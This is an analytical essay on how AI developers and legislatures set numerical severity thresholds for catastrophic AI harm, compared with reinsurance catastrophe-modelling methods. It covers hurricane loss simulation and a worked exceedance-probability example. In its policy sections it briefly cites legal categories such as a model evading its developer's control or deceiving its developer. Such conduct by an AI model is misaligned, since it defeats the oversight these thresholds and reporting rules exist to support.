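# Setting severity thresholds for AI catastrophe with the methods of catastrophe modelling

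## What severity thresholds do AI developers and laws use?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from those models, usually called safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

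These documents began as voluntary promises and are becoming legal obligations. California now requires large developers to write a "frontier AI framework", which the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly treat such frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

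Some AI developers and legislators define "catastrophic" by a number of deaths or a sum of money, while others define it in words. The numerical thresholds differ by factors of tens to hundreds.

### Severity, capability and risk

"Threshold" has three easily confused meanings in this field. A severity threshold is the amount of harm (deaths, injuries or economic damage) above which an event counts as severe or catastrophic. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm, in a footnote on its first page, as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

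A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. In the same document, OpenAI sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The definition describes what the model can do and doesn't specify a number of deaths or a financial loss. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, names Astra as the company's first model at that level.

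A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a stated severity. The clear examples come from outside AI. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for instance, regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. Researchers have proposed similar limits for AI, but developers tend to write "acceptable" without giving a figure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy that the company published in 2026, says that the decision to accept leftover risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm", but gives no figure for either at that point. xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, repeats two of OpenAI's sentences on the subject word for word in a framework that took effect a month later.

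The three kinds of threshold work together. A severity threshold defines which outcomes to worry about, a capability threshold defines which models could help cause them, and a risk threshold sets how likely is too likely. A developer can define capability very precisely but leave severity and probability vague, and this roughly describes the field today.

### Why reinsurance is worth a look

Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy, mainly against very large losses. A company that insures a hundred thousand houses on one coast can pay for ordinary fires out of premiums, but it can't pay for a hurricane that damages a third of the houses in one night. It therefore buys cover from a reinsurer, which pays the part of the loss above an agreed amount.

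That agreed amount is a kind of severity threshold. Before signing, both sides have to settle what counts as one hurricane, which losses count and how often losses are likely to exceed the threshold. If they get the frequency wrong, one of them overpays for years or goes bankrupt. The practice also covers the right range of disasters, those that kill dozens to thousands of people or cost billions but fall far short of human extinction. Because the worst hurricane on record is rarely the worst one possible, reinsurers have had to learn to estimate losses that nobody has yet seen.

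These methods may not carry over to AI, which has no historical record comparable to a century of storm tracks. But the people who write AI thresholds face much the same questions, and most have answered them without any visible method.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI has two severity thresholds in force at once. Its first framework, a beta version from December 2023, defined catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". The April 2025 version changed "many" to "thousands". Severity is one of five conditions that a type of AI ability must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. The other four are a plausible causal path to the harm, a way to measure the ability, a harm that people could not already achieve with older tools, and effects that are immediate or cannot be remedied. Some of OpenAI's scenarios far exceed the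 severity threshold, such as a new pathogen that "could cause millions of deaths", which it describes for the highest level of biological capability.

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The systemic risks it covers include a model materially contributing to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in a single incident. The thresholds in this framework and the older one differ by a factor of at least 40 in deaths and 200 in dollars. OpenAI explains that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and to reflect the company's own evolving practice. This explains why there are two definitions, but not how either number was chosen.

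Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older document, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security at length but does not mention the definition of severe harm.

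Anthropic has moved away from figures. Its first policy, in September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of devastation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. The company declines to adopt any statutory definition there and addresses California's figures in separate compliance documents. The one remaining benchmark is in a footnote, which limits the capability threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to those that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

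COVID-19 killed around seven million people by official counts, and considerably more by estimates of excess deaths, so this is a far higher bar than any of the numbers above. It is a useful anchor because researchers can measure the pandemic's effects. However, the footnote doesn't specify which consequences to compare, and a weapon might match the pandemic's economic cost with a small fraction of its deaths. The benchmark also covers only novel weapons. For known chemical and biological agents, Anthropic requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages" and gives no benchmark.

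Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, has two grades of harm. "Critical capability levels" mark the point at which a model without safeguards may pose heightened risk of severe harm. "Tracked capability levels", new in this version, cover harm that is "significant but not severe". For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is probability multiplied by size, so this threshold seems to need a number, but the framework doesn't give one. The glossary has entries for both capability levels but not for "significant" or "severe", so readers can't tell where the line between them falls.

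xAI's definition changed twice in about sixteen months. A February 2025 draft from xAI (2025) singled out requests to its models that carried a foreseeable, more than trivial risk of killing over a hundred people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) kept those figures in August. By December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) included California's statutory definition in its scope. The June 2026 version describes harm in European terms, as effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and its sections on identifying and accepting risk use no count of deaths or dollars.

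Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version came out on April 8, 2026, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026), starts with catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Meta then works out threat scenarios that could produce each outcome and asks how much a model would contribute to carrying them out. This is closer to how a catastrophe modeller would begin, with a describable event instead of a total.

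### What the laws contain

California's legislature put the first widely debated numerical threshold in SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and actions by a model with little human oversight, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other grave harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

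Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. An earlier draft of the bill set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people, with the same $1 billion threshold for property.

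A threshold's reach depends on which harms it counts as well as on the number. SB 53 Counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI's compliance document refers to fatalities. An attack that killed ten people and maimed sixty would exceed California's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's paraphrase of it. However, OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so its definition may also cover events that fall below them.

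The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the state legislature in June 2025 defined critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments remodelled it on California's law, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. In June 2026, a policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) recommended wider use of a definition in line with SB 53 and described that definition as consistent with existing state law. Anthropic, too, now defines the term in two ways, in plain language for its own policy and with California's numbers for the rules it wants everybody to follow.

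The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but sets no minimum number of victims. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four risks for them to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act's best-known number, 10²⁵ computing operations, is a threshold for the computation used to train a model and doesn't measure harm.

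| Document | Date | Harm that counts | Limits on the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first policy | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | An AI model directly causes it |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | August 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model acting with little oversight |
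| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2 | April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Immediate or beyond remedy |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion | Weapons, or criminal conduct by a model |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | In words | Four named risks |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | August 2025 (draft February) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
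| California SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Single incident; listed kinds of model conduct |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
| Meta, version 2 | April 2026 | Named catastrophic outcomes | Three risk areas |
| Google, version 3.1 | April 2026 | "Significant" and "severe", without figures | Four risk areas |
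| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Single incident |
| xAI, June framework | June 2026 | In words | Four risk areas |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | Plain meaning; COVID-19 for novel weapons | Varies by capability threshold |

### Where the numbers came from

The choice of these numbers is mostly unexplained. The fullest reason any developer gives is one sentence in a footnote, where OpenAI says it sets a high bar to ensure that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". This is a fair reason for a high bar, but it would support five hundred or ten thousand deaths about as well as "thousands".

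Some of these similarities come from borrowing. The 50 people and $1 billion in OpenAI's newer framework come from California law, as does the definition that xAI adopted in December 2025. OpenAI also credits Meta's earlier framework as a partial source for its five conditions, which include severity. Other matches have no documented source. OpenAI's 2025 definition matches examples that Anthropic gave in 2023. In 2025, xAI's draft, an early version of SB 53 and New York's bill all paired 100 people with $1 billion. The drafters may have read each other's work, or these may be the numbers that come to mind when people imagine a disaster.

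The statutes do not show how their figures were derived either. The text of SB 53 does not explain why the death threshold should be 50 rather than 100, or why the dollar threshold stayed the same when the death threshold was halved. If the two thresholds were meant to mark equally bad events, changing one was a reason to reconsider the other. Every figure in the table is also round. That is not an objection in itself, since regulators round their numbers too, but it fits a choice by judgement better than a calculation.

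### What the numbers do

A severity threshold can do several jobs, and a number that suits one may be wrong for another.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses a severity threshold to help decide which types of ability the company tracks. After that, it relies mostly on capability thresholds. For example, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded from an assessment of Astra's abilities that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In response, OpenAI extended its monitoring and applied its strictest security rules to work with the model, as it described later that month.

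OpenAI's severity threshold fell by a factor of forty or more between its 2025 and 2026 frameworks, but the upper cyber and biological tiers of the 2026 framework repeat the High and Critical levels of the 2025 one almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived these capability thresholds from the amount of harm, at least some of them would probably have changed. OpenAI may believe that a model able to help kill fifty people is also able to help kill thousands. That may well be right for biological weapons, but it is much less obvious for cyberattacks, and OpenAI does not make the argument.

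California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. Its threshold is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, which determines much of what the framework must cover. Some incidents must be reported well before 50 people are hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the EU Code, a single death linked to a model can oblige the developer to notify the authorities within days.

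SB 1047 would have applied its severity threshold to release decisions, barring developers from making a model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature included a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act. xAI's August 2025 policy instead applied its threshold to single requests to a model. Its heightened safeguards focused on requests that posed a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than a hundred deaths, though some vetted users could still get answers.

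Outside reviewers have found the link between thresholds and action weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Meta was the only company it rated with outcome-based thresholds, but judged its trigger for safeguards too high. The index credited xAI with quantitative thresholds but criticised it for not specifying how crossing one would lead to any safeguard. Both judgements predate the 2026 versions.

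The consequences of setting a threshold wrongly depend on what it is for. A reporting threshold that is too low makes officials read some unnecessary paperwork, whereas a policy scope threshold that is too high may leave a whole class of disasters, such as a cyberattack that costs $30 billion, without any threat model. So OpenAI's two thresholds don't necessarily contradict each other, but this would be easier to judge if the company had explained what each was for and how it chose them.

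### Four tests of a calibrated threshold

A calibrated threshold is set from evidence by a stated method, so that others can check and revise it. A threshold can meet this standard and still be wrong. Reinsurers and safety regulators often revise their figures, and they can because they know what the old figure was based on. Four tests distinguish a calibrated severity threshold from one that is just a round number.

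1. It defines the event. SB 53 requires a "single incident", which is a start, but suppose a model steals ten dollars from each of 150 million accounts over five months. Is that one incident or 150 million? Reinsurance contracts settle the equivalent question for storms by fixing a number of hours within which all the damage counts as one loss.

2. It defines the unit of harm. Deaths, deaths plus serious injuries, property damage and economic damage are different quantities, and the documents above use all of them. A cyberattack that closes a country's ports for a week could cost billions in lost trade while damaging very little property. The unit also needs a time limit, because deaths from a chemical release can continue for decades.

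3. It comes with an estimated frequency: how often events of that size happen already, from any cause, and how much more often they might happen with AI. OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and Google weighs "the historical incidence and severity of related events" when it decides whether to accept a risk. Those are the right ingredients, but neither company attaches a frequency to its definition of severe harm.

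4. It has a stated reason for the cut-off, one that explains why the line is here and not at half or double the amount. The reason might be that losses above this size exceed what insurers can pay, or that hospitals in a large city run out of beds. What matters is that evidence could prove it wrong. If a city turned out to have twice the beds, the threshold should move, whereas it is hard to think of any finding that would shift a line whose only support is that the bar ought to be high.

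## How does a catastrophe model estimate losses that have not yet happened?

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of possible disasters, the property in their path and the damage they would do. Insurers use it to estimate how often losses of a given size will occur, including losses larger than any on record. The AI thresholds lack such an estimate. Hurricanes are the best example for learning the method, because modellers have worked on them longest and have more than a century of storm records.

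### Why insurers turned to simulation

In the mid-1980s, the insurer Commercial Union Assurance asked an employee, Karen Clark, to work out how much it could lose to a hurricane. At the time, underwriters relied on rules of thumb (PropertyCasualty360, 2012). The standard statistical alternative was to adjust past catastrophe losses for inflation and project them forward.

Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, explained why averaging past losses works badly for disasters. Large disasters are rare, so there are few losses to average, and in the long gaps between them people move, building codes change and repairs become more expensive. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake caused losses of $364 million, or about $4.5 billion in 1985 prices. But some estimates in the 1980s put the cost of a repeat above $30 billion, mainly because far more property stood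 near the fault by then.

Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), now part of Verisk, in 1987. Most insurers kept their old methods until Hurricane Andrew crossed south Florida on August 24, 1992. Within hours AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, and much of the industry didn't believe it. Insurers had based their worst case for Florida on Hurricane Hugo, which cost them about $4 billion in 1989, mostly in South Carolina. Clark told PropertyCasualty360 (2012) that the industry "tended to look at what just happened versus what could happen." Andrew's final insured losses were $15.5 billion, according to Churney and Ma (2012), both of AIR.

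Hurricane Andrew helped bankrupt eleven insurers. Losses like these led to the spread of catastrophe models, according to Gascoigne, Saville and Douglas (2019) in *How appropriate is catastrophe modelling in assessing and communicating climate change impacts?* Some of the largest insurers also came close to failing, and Allstate's parent company had to rescue it. Allstate paid out $1.9 billion, $500 million more than all its profits from 53 years in Florida, according to *Natural Catastrophes and Insurer Solvency*, part of a report by the United Nations climate panel (IPCC).

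Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Clark (1992) argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm was not a freak event. By her account, its top winds nearly matched those of Hugo, which had struck South Carolina, but Andrew struck Dade County, which alone had more than half as many people as that whole state. The National Hurricane Center later upgraded Andrew to the highest category, so the storm was rarer than she thought, but her point about population still holds. AIR estimated in 2012 that the same hurricane would cost insurers $56.7 billion. Claims Journal's *Can the Florida Insurance Market Withstand a $100B Repeat of Hurricane Andrew?* (2022) reported an estimate of up to $100 billion, based largely on growth in property and population.

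### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

Clark's 1986 model had the same structure modellers use today. It begins with a set of simulated hurricanes. Clark's records covered the 86 years from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes made landfall in the United States. Twenty-six of those years had none, 29 had one and only one year had more than four. She fitted a probability distribution to these counts, and the computer draws the number of hurricanes in each simulated year from it.

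The computer then draws a place for each landfall. Several stretches of coast had no hurricane in the record but might still be hit, so Clark smoothed the counts by averaging each 50-mile segment with its neighbours. The computer next draws the storm's central pressure (the main influence on its winds), radius, forward speed and direction, each from its own distribution, which varies along the coast. A very deep storm may never have hit a large city directly in 86 years, but random draws will eventually combine the two, so the model comes to include disasters that nobody has seen. Before Andrew, AIR's event set included Florida hurricanes that would cost insurers more than $40 billion.

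The event set also depends on judgement. Meteorologists chose the upper and lower limits for Clark's storm variables in a way she called "somewhat subjectively", and no simulated hurricane could fall outside them. Modellers now supplement the historical statistics with physics. *Insights into Industrial Catastrophe Risk Climate Peril Modelling* (Guin, Tolwinski-Ward and colleagues, 2024) describes how Verisk has used weather-forecasting models since the late 1990s to simulate European winter storms, whose winds are less orderly than a hurricane's. For floods, the company has simulated 10,000 years of weather.

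After creating a storm, the model calculates the hazard at each site. Clark's version calculated the wind speed in every zip code from the distance to the eye and the hours since landfall. Verisk now also accounts for how long the wind lasts, because hours of strong wind loosen fasteners and can turn minor damage into a total loss.

Exposure is a list of the buildings at those sites, with each one's location, construction, age and rebuilding cost. Before Hurricane Andrew, reinsurers typically had only insured values by state. In Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), a reinsurance broker said that county-level data would have been "crazy granular" then. A model can't make up for such coarse data, because a hurricane may devastate one county and leave the next almost untouched.

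A vulnerability function then converts wind speed into a damage ratio, the share of a building's value that the storm destroys. Engineers derive these functions from past claims and the physics of how structures fail. If the ratio for one type of house at a given wind speed is 20%, a house of that type worth $300,000 suffers $60,000 of damage. Modellers also raise their estimates to account for demand surge, the rise in the price of builders and materials when thousands of people need them at once. Verisk estimates that demand surge could add 23% to the cost of a 100-year hurricane in the United States.

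The last step applies the insurance terms. Suppose the owner's policy has a deductible of 10% of the house's value, so the owner pays the first $30,000 and the insurer pays the other $30,000. If the storm does the same damage to 50,000 such houses, it causes $3 billion of damage and costs the insurer $1.5 billion. If the insurer has bought reinsurance for losses above $1 billion, the reinsurer pays $500 million. The storm would therefore meet a $1 billion threshold for total damage or for the insurer's loss before reinsurance, but not for the reinsurer's loss, so anyone setting a threshold has to specify whose loss it measures.

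### Event tables, year tables and two layers of uncertainty

Modellers store the results in two kinds of table. An event loss table has one row for each simulated disaster, with its annual rate and the average loss it would cause the portfolio. A year loss table lists simulated years, with the disasters that happened in each and what they cost. A year can have no disasters or several.

Verisk's set contains 100,000 simulated years, each an alternative version of the same year with today's buildings and climate. The set has to be large because the events that matter most are rare. An event with an annual rate of 0.002 would occur twice on average in a 1,000-year simulation, and about one such simulation in seven would miss it. Florida's regulators require Verisk to show that its loss estimates stabilise within 50,000 simulated years, even for the small county of Nassau.

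The tables include two kinds of uncertainty. Primary uncertainty is about whether an event happens in a given year. Secondary uncertainty is about how large the loss is if it does, since the wind estimate is imperfect and two similar houses in the same wind can suffer quite different damage. Neither covers the chance that the modeller has the wrong rate. Some modellers account for this by drawing a slightly different hurricane rate for each simulated year, which spreads out the results. This method still leaves out any kind of disaster the modeller never thought of.

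### A worked example

Four events are enough to show how the main measures work. The first three columns below are an event loss table, and the other columns are derived from them.

| Event | Annual rate | Loss | Contribution to average annual loss | Annual chance of an event this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 14.1% | 7 years |
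| B | 0.04 | $5 billion | $0.2 billion | 5.1% | 20 years |
| C | 0.01 | $40 billion | $0.4 billion | 1.2% | 84 years |
| D | 0.002 | $300 billion | $0.6 billion | 0.2% | 500 years |

The average annual loss is the mean loss per year over all years, including the many without a disaster. Each event contributes its rate multiplied by its loss, and the four contributions add up to $1.3 billion. Event D accounts for 46% of the total, although it happens only about once in 500 years.

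This is also why recent claims mislead. An insurer with 50 years of records has a 55% chance of having seen neither C nor D. The average annual loss in its records would then be around $0.3 billion, less than a quarter of the true figure, and the records would show no sign of the error.

The exceedance probability is the chance that a loss exceeds a given size within a year. Modellers usually assume that events occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). If the combined annual rate of a group of events is *r*, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−*r*). Events of $40 billion or more have a combined rate of 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, so the chance is 1 − exp(−0.012), or about 1.2%. The return period is one divided by this probability, or 84 years. The gaps between such losses can be shorter or longer than that, and the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage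 is about 30%.

An exceedance curve plots the probability that losses will reach or exceed each size. An occurrence curve uses the largest single event of each year, while an aggregate curve uses the year's total. The annual chance of a single event causing at least $10 billion in losses is 1.19%. The chance that the year's total reaches $10 billion is slightly higher, at 1.27%, because two B events in the same year also reach that amount. The gap is small here because the events are few and independent, but it widens for perils such as thunderstorms that strike many times a year. California's AI threshold applies to a single incident, so it is on an occurrence basis.

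The probable maximum loss is the loss at a return period that an insurer or its regulator chooses, often 100 or 250 years. The name is misleading because larger losses are possible, and the model usually contains some. In the example, the loss from a single event is $40 billion at return periods of 90 and 100 years, but $5 billion at 80 years. Real models have many thousands of events and much smoother curves. Even so, anyone who sets a severity threshold by return period needs a reason for choosing that period as well as a good model.

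Tail value at risk is the average loss in the years beyond the chosen point. In the example, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.2% of all years with event D and another 0.8% in which event C is the largest loss, so the average is $92 billion. If D cost $600 billion instead of $300 billion, the average annual loss would rise to $1.9 billion and the tail value at risk to $152 billion, but the 100-year loss would stay at $40 billion. An insurer or government that looked only at the 100-year loss would not notice that its worst case had doubled.

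Secondary uncertainty also changes the curve. If event C costs $20 billion half the time and $60 billion the other half, its average loss is still $40 billion, so the average annual loss doesn't change. But the annual chance of an event that costs more than $50 billion rises from 0.2% to 0.7%, and the return period falls from 500 years to about 143. A model that gives every event a single fixed loss therefore tends to understate the tail.

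Clark came to distrust the industry's focus on probable maximum loss, and in a 2012 interview with PropertyCasualty360 she recommended using "characteristic events" instead. The modeller fixes the strength of the hazard, for example a 100-year wind for that part of the coast, and moves the storm along the shore to find where it would cause the insurer the largest loss. This estimate is easier to check than a point far out on a loss curve, because outsiders can debate whether the storm is realistic.

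### Current estimates for the world

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the world's average annual insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion. The figures below for rarer years come from the aggregate curve, so each is a total for a whole year.

| Verisk's global estimate | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual insured loss | $87 billion | $171 billion |
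| 20-year loss (5% annual chance) | $176 billion | $309 billion |
| 100-year loss (1%) | $285 billion | $477 billion |
| 250-year loss (0.4%) | $359 billion | $606 billion |

The average has nearly doubled in five years. By Verisk's figures, the value of property in the countries it models grew about 7% a year. That growth alone would have raised the average from $87 billion to roughly $122 billion, so more than half of the increase seems to come from changes to the estimate. Verisk lists new models for more regions and perils, better data and updates to its view of risk. A threshold tied to "the 100-year loss" would have moved by $192 billion in that time, partly because the estimate changed.

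The 100-year losses for different regions can't be added up to get the global 100-year loss, because the regions rarely have their worst years together. Verisk's figures for the five regions sum to $694 billion, while its global figure is $477 billion. Reinsurers depend on the worst years not coinciding, but that assumption has to be checked for each new peril, since a flaw in widely used software could cause losses in Tokyo and Miami at the same time.

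All these figures leave out uninsured damage, which makes up most of the economic loss. Verisk estimates that insurance covers about 38% of the economic loss from natural disasters, with 53% in North America and 14% in Asia. On that basis, the average annual economic loss is more than $450 billion, though Verisk stresses that the insured share is very uncertain.

The reinsurer Swiss Re uses its own models. Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026) puts insured losses at $107 billion for 2025 and projects $148 billion for 2026 if losses follow their long-run trend. Losses could reach $320 billion in a peak year. In September 2026, Balz Grollimund, Swiss Re's head of catastrophe perils, told the industry to prepare for a year above $300 billion, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Brace for a $300bn+ loss year, says Swiss Re*. He expects a hurricane or earthquake in a heavily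 insured area to cause such a year, and thinks insurers have been lucky recently.

Swiss Re gives a year of that size a 10% chance, whereas Verisk gives a loss of $309 billion or more a 5% chance. Two of the best-equipped firms, working on the perils with the longest records, therefore differ by about a factor of two on how likely a $300 billion year is. Some of the gap may come from what each firm counts. The amounts large reinsurers have budgeted for catastrophes in 2026 imply a lower industry-wide loss of about $105 billion, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*.

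Actual losses have also been lower than Verisk's average, at $139 billion a year over the past five years after adjustment for inflation and growth in property. This is weak evidence that the model's estimate is too high, because a few very large years pull up the mean and most years fall below it. In the four-event example, 86% of years have no loss. Verisk sells models and Swiss Re sells reinsurance, so both have some commercial interest in caution, but their argument about quiet years is sound. Howard (2026), in *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Expected to Average $171 Billion Annually*, quotes Verisk's chief research officer, Jay Guin, as saying that the outcome of one hurricane season does not determine the figure.

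### What disasters have revealed about the models

One disaster can't confirm or refute an estimate of the 100-year loss. Even if the estimate is correct, there is about a 10% chance that a loss will exceed it within a decade. But a disaster can show that the model left out a cause of the damage, as several have.

When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the modelling firms' first loss estimates reached at most around $25 billion. Private insurers eventually paid about $40 billion. The models simulated wind and some coastal flooding, but they did not include the failure of the levees that protected New Orleans, or the effect on repair costs when most of a city's residents have left.

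The Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 had a magnitude of about 9, which was above the upper limit that official Japanese assessments had assumed for that part of the Japan Trench. Commercial modellers had built their event sets on the same science. Their rules for generating earthquakes excluded one this large, so running more simulations would not have produced it. Most of their models also left out tsunamis, and the tsunami caused much of the destruction and nearly all the deaths.

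Later that year, floods in Thailand cost insurers some $15 billion. Most insurers had no flood model for the country. Many also didn't know how many of the factories they covered stood on the same flood plain, or how many manufacturers elsewhere depended on those factories for parts. The main gap was in the exposure data, so better rainfall science would have helped only a little.

After the losses of 2011, some in the industry complained that the models were wrong too often. Churney and Ma, replying for AIR, quoted the statistician George Box, who wrote that all models are wrong but some are useful. They argued that gaps in human knowledge will always limit a model's accuracy, but that insurers had still become much harder to bankrupt. After the record hurricane seasons of 2004 and 2005, only three very small Florida companies became insolvent, none of them because of Katrina. Insurers had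 fared considerably worse after Andrew. The improvement is better evidence that insurers had started to prepare for large losses than that the models' estimates were accurate, and higher prices after Andrew must also have helped.

When an event has surprised modellers, they have usually responded by adding what their model left out. Guin and colleagues give two examples from Verisk. In both 1990 and 1999, several severe storms hit Europe in quick succession, so the company changed its model to let storms arrive in clusters. The simple Poisson assumption in the worked example above would underestimate how often such runs occur. After Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and Hurricane Florence in 2018, in which rain caused much of the damage, Verisk added a separate flood component to its hurricane model.

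Verisk now calculates that its models cover the types of event responsible for 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025. That figure includes any loss for which a model of the peril and place existed, even if the model was badly wrong. It is also an average over ten years with no event like the 2011 Tohoku earthquake.

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 tested an existing catastrophe model. They cost insurers about $40 billion, by far the largest wildfire loss on record. Knowing the hazard alone would not have been enough to predict this loss. According to Swiss Re Institute, California's burned area in 2025 was only about a third of the recent average, but the fires destroyed nearly three times the usual number of buildings because strong winds carried embers into dense and expensive neighbourhoods.

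Verisk reports that these fires "fell within the modeled range". That is better than Tohoku, but a set of 100,000 simulated years ought to contain almost anything plausible. Verisk's report doesn't include the return period that the model gave to a $40 billion fire loss before January 2025, which would be more informative. A return period of 50 years would suggest that insurers had ignored a clear warning, while one of 5,000 years would suggest that the model was probably wrong.

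Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Guin and colleagues acknowledge that Verisk publishes little in peer-reviewed journals, partly to protect its intellectual property, and that it doesn't try to make its results reproducible as academic researchers do. Customers who license a model get hundreds of pages of documentation and the simulated events. The Verisk scientists argue that constant use by well-qualified customers tests a model more rigorously than a typical journal review does. This is plausible for ordinary storms, where customers can compare the model with their own claims records, but less convincing for the 250-year loss, because customers have no record of a loss that rare.

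### Disputes that the record can't settle

After the 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, modellers disagreed about whether the long-run average still described the present. The Atlantic had warmed, and warm water strengthens hurricanes. In 2006 Risk Management Solutions, a competitor of AIR, based its standard model on the hurricane activity it expected over the next five years, which raised modelled losses in Florida and along the Gulf Coast by about 40%. No major hurricane struck the United States again until 2017.

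The quiet years are weaker evidence against the forecasts than they seem. Suppose major hurricanes strike the country 0.6 times a year on average, and a forecaster raises the estimate to 0.8. The chance of five years without one is 5% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher. The quiet spell therefore favours the lower rate by less than three to one, too little to change the mind of anyone with good physical reasons for the higher one. An error of a third in the rate matters a great deal to an insurer, but it can go undetected for decades.

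AIR instead let customers choose. In 2010, while scientists still disagreed about why the Atlantic was warm, it released an alternative set of hurricanes for warm-ocean conditions alongside the set it had calibrated to the whole historical record. This approach is more honest about the uncertainty, but it leaves the decision to people who may prefer the set that costs them less. Verisk's current model, however, sets expected hurricane activity above the level in the historical record, on the grounds that Atlantic temperatures are very unlikely to return to those of the 1960s to 1980s.

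Specialists also disagree about method, even for severe thunderstorms, which have thousands of recorded events and now cost insurers more than $50 billion a year. *Why your carrier's storm model vintage matters at renewal* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Karen Clark's present firm, Karen Clark & Company, argues that traditional statistical models suit hurricanes reasonably well but not severe thunderstorms. Thunderstorms are so local and develop so fast that past ones are a poor guide to the next. The firm sells an AI-informed alternative, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

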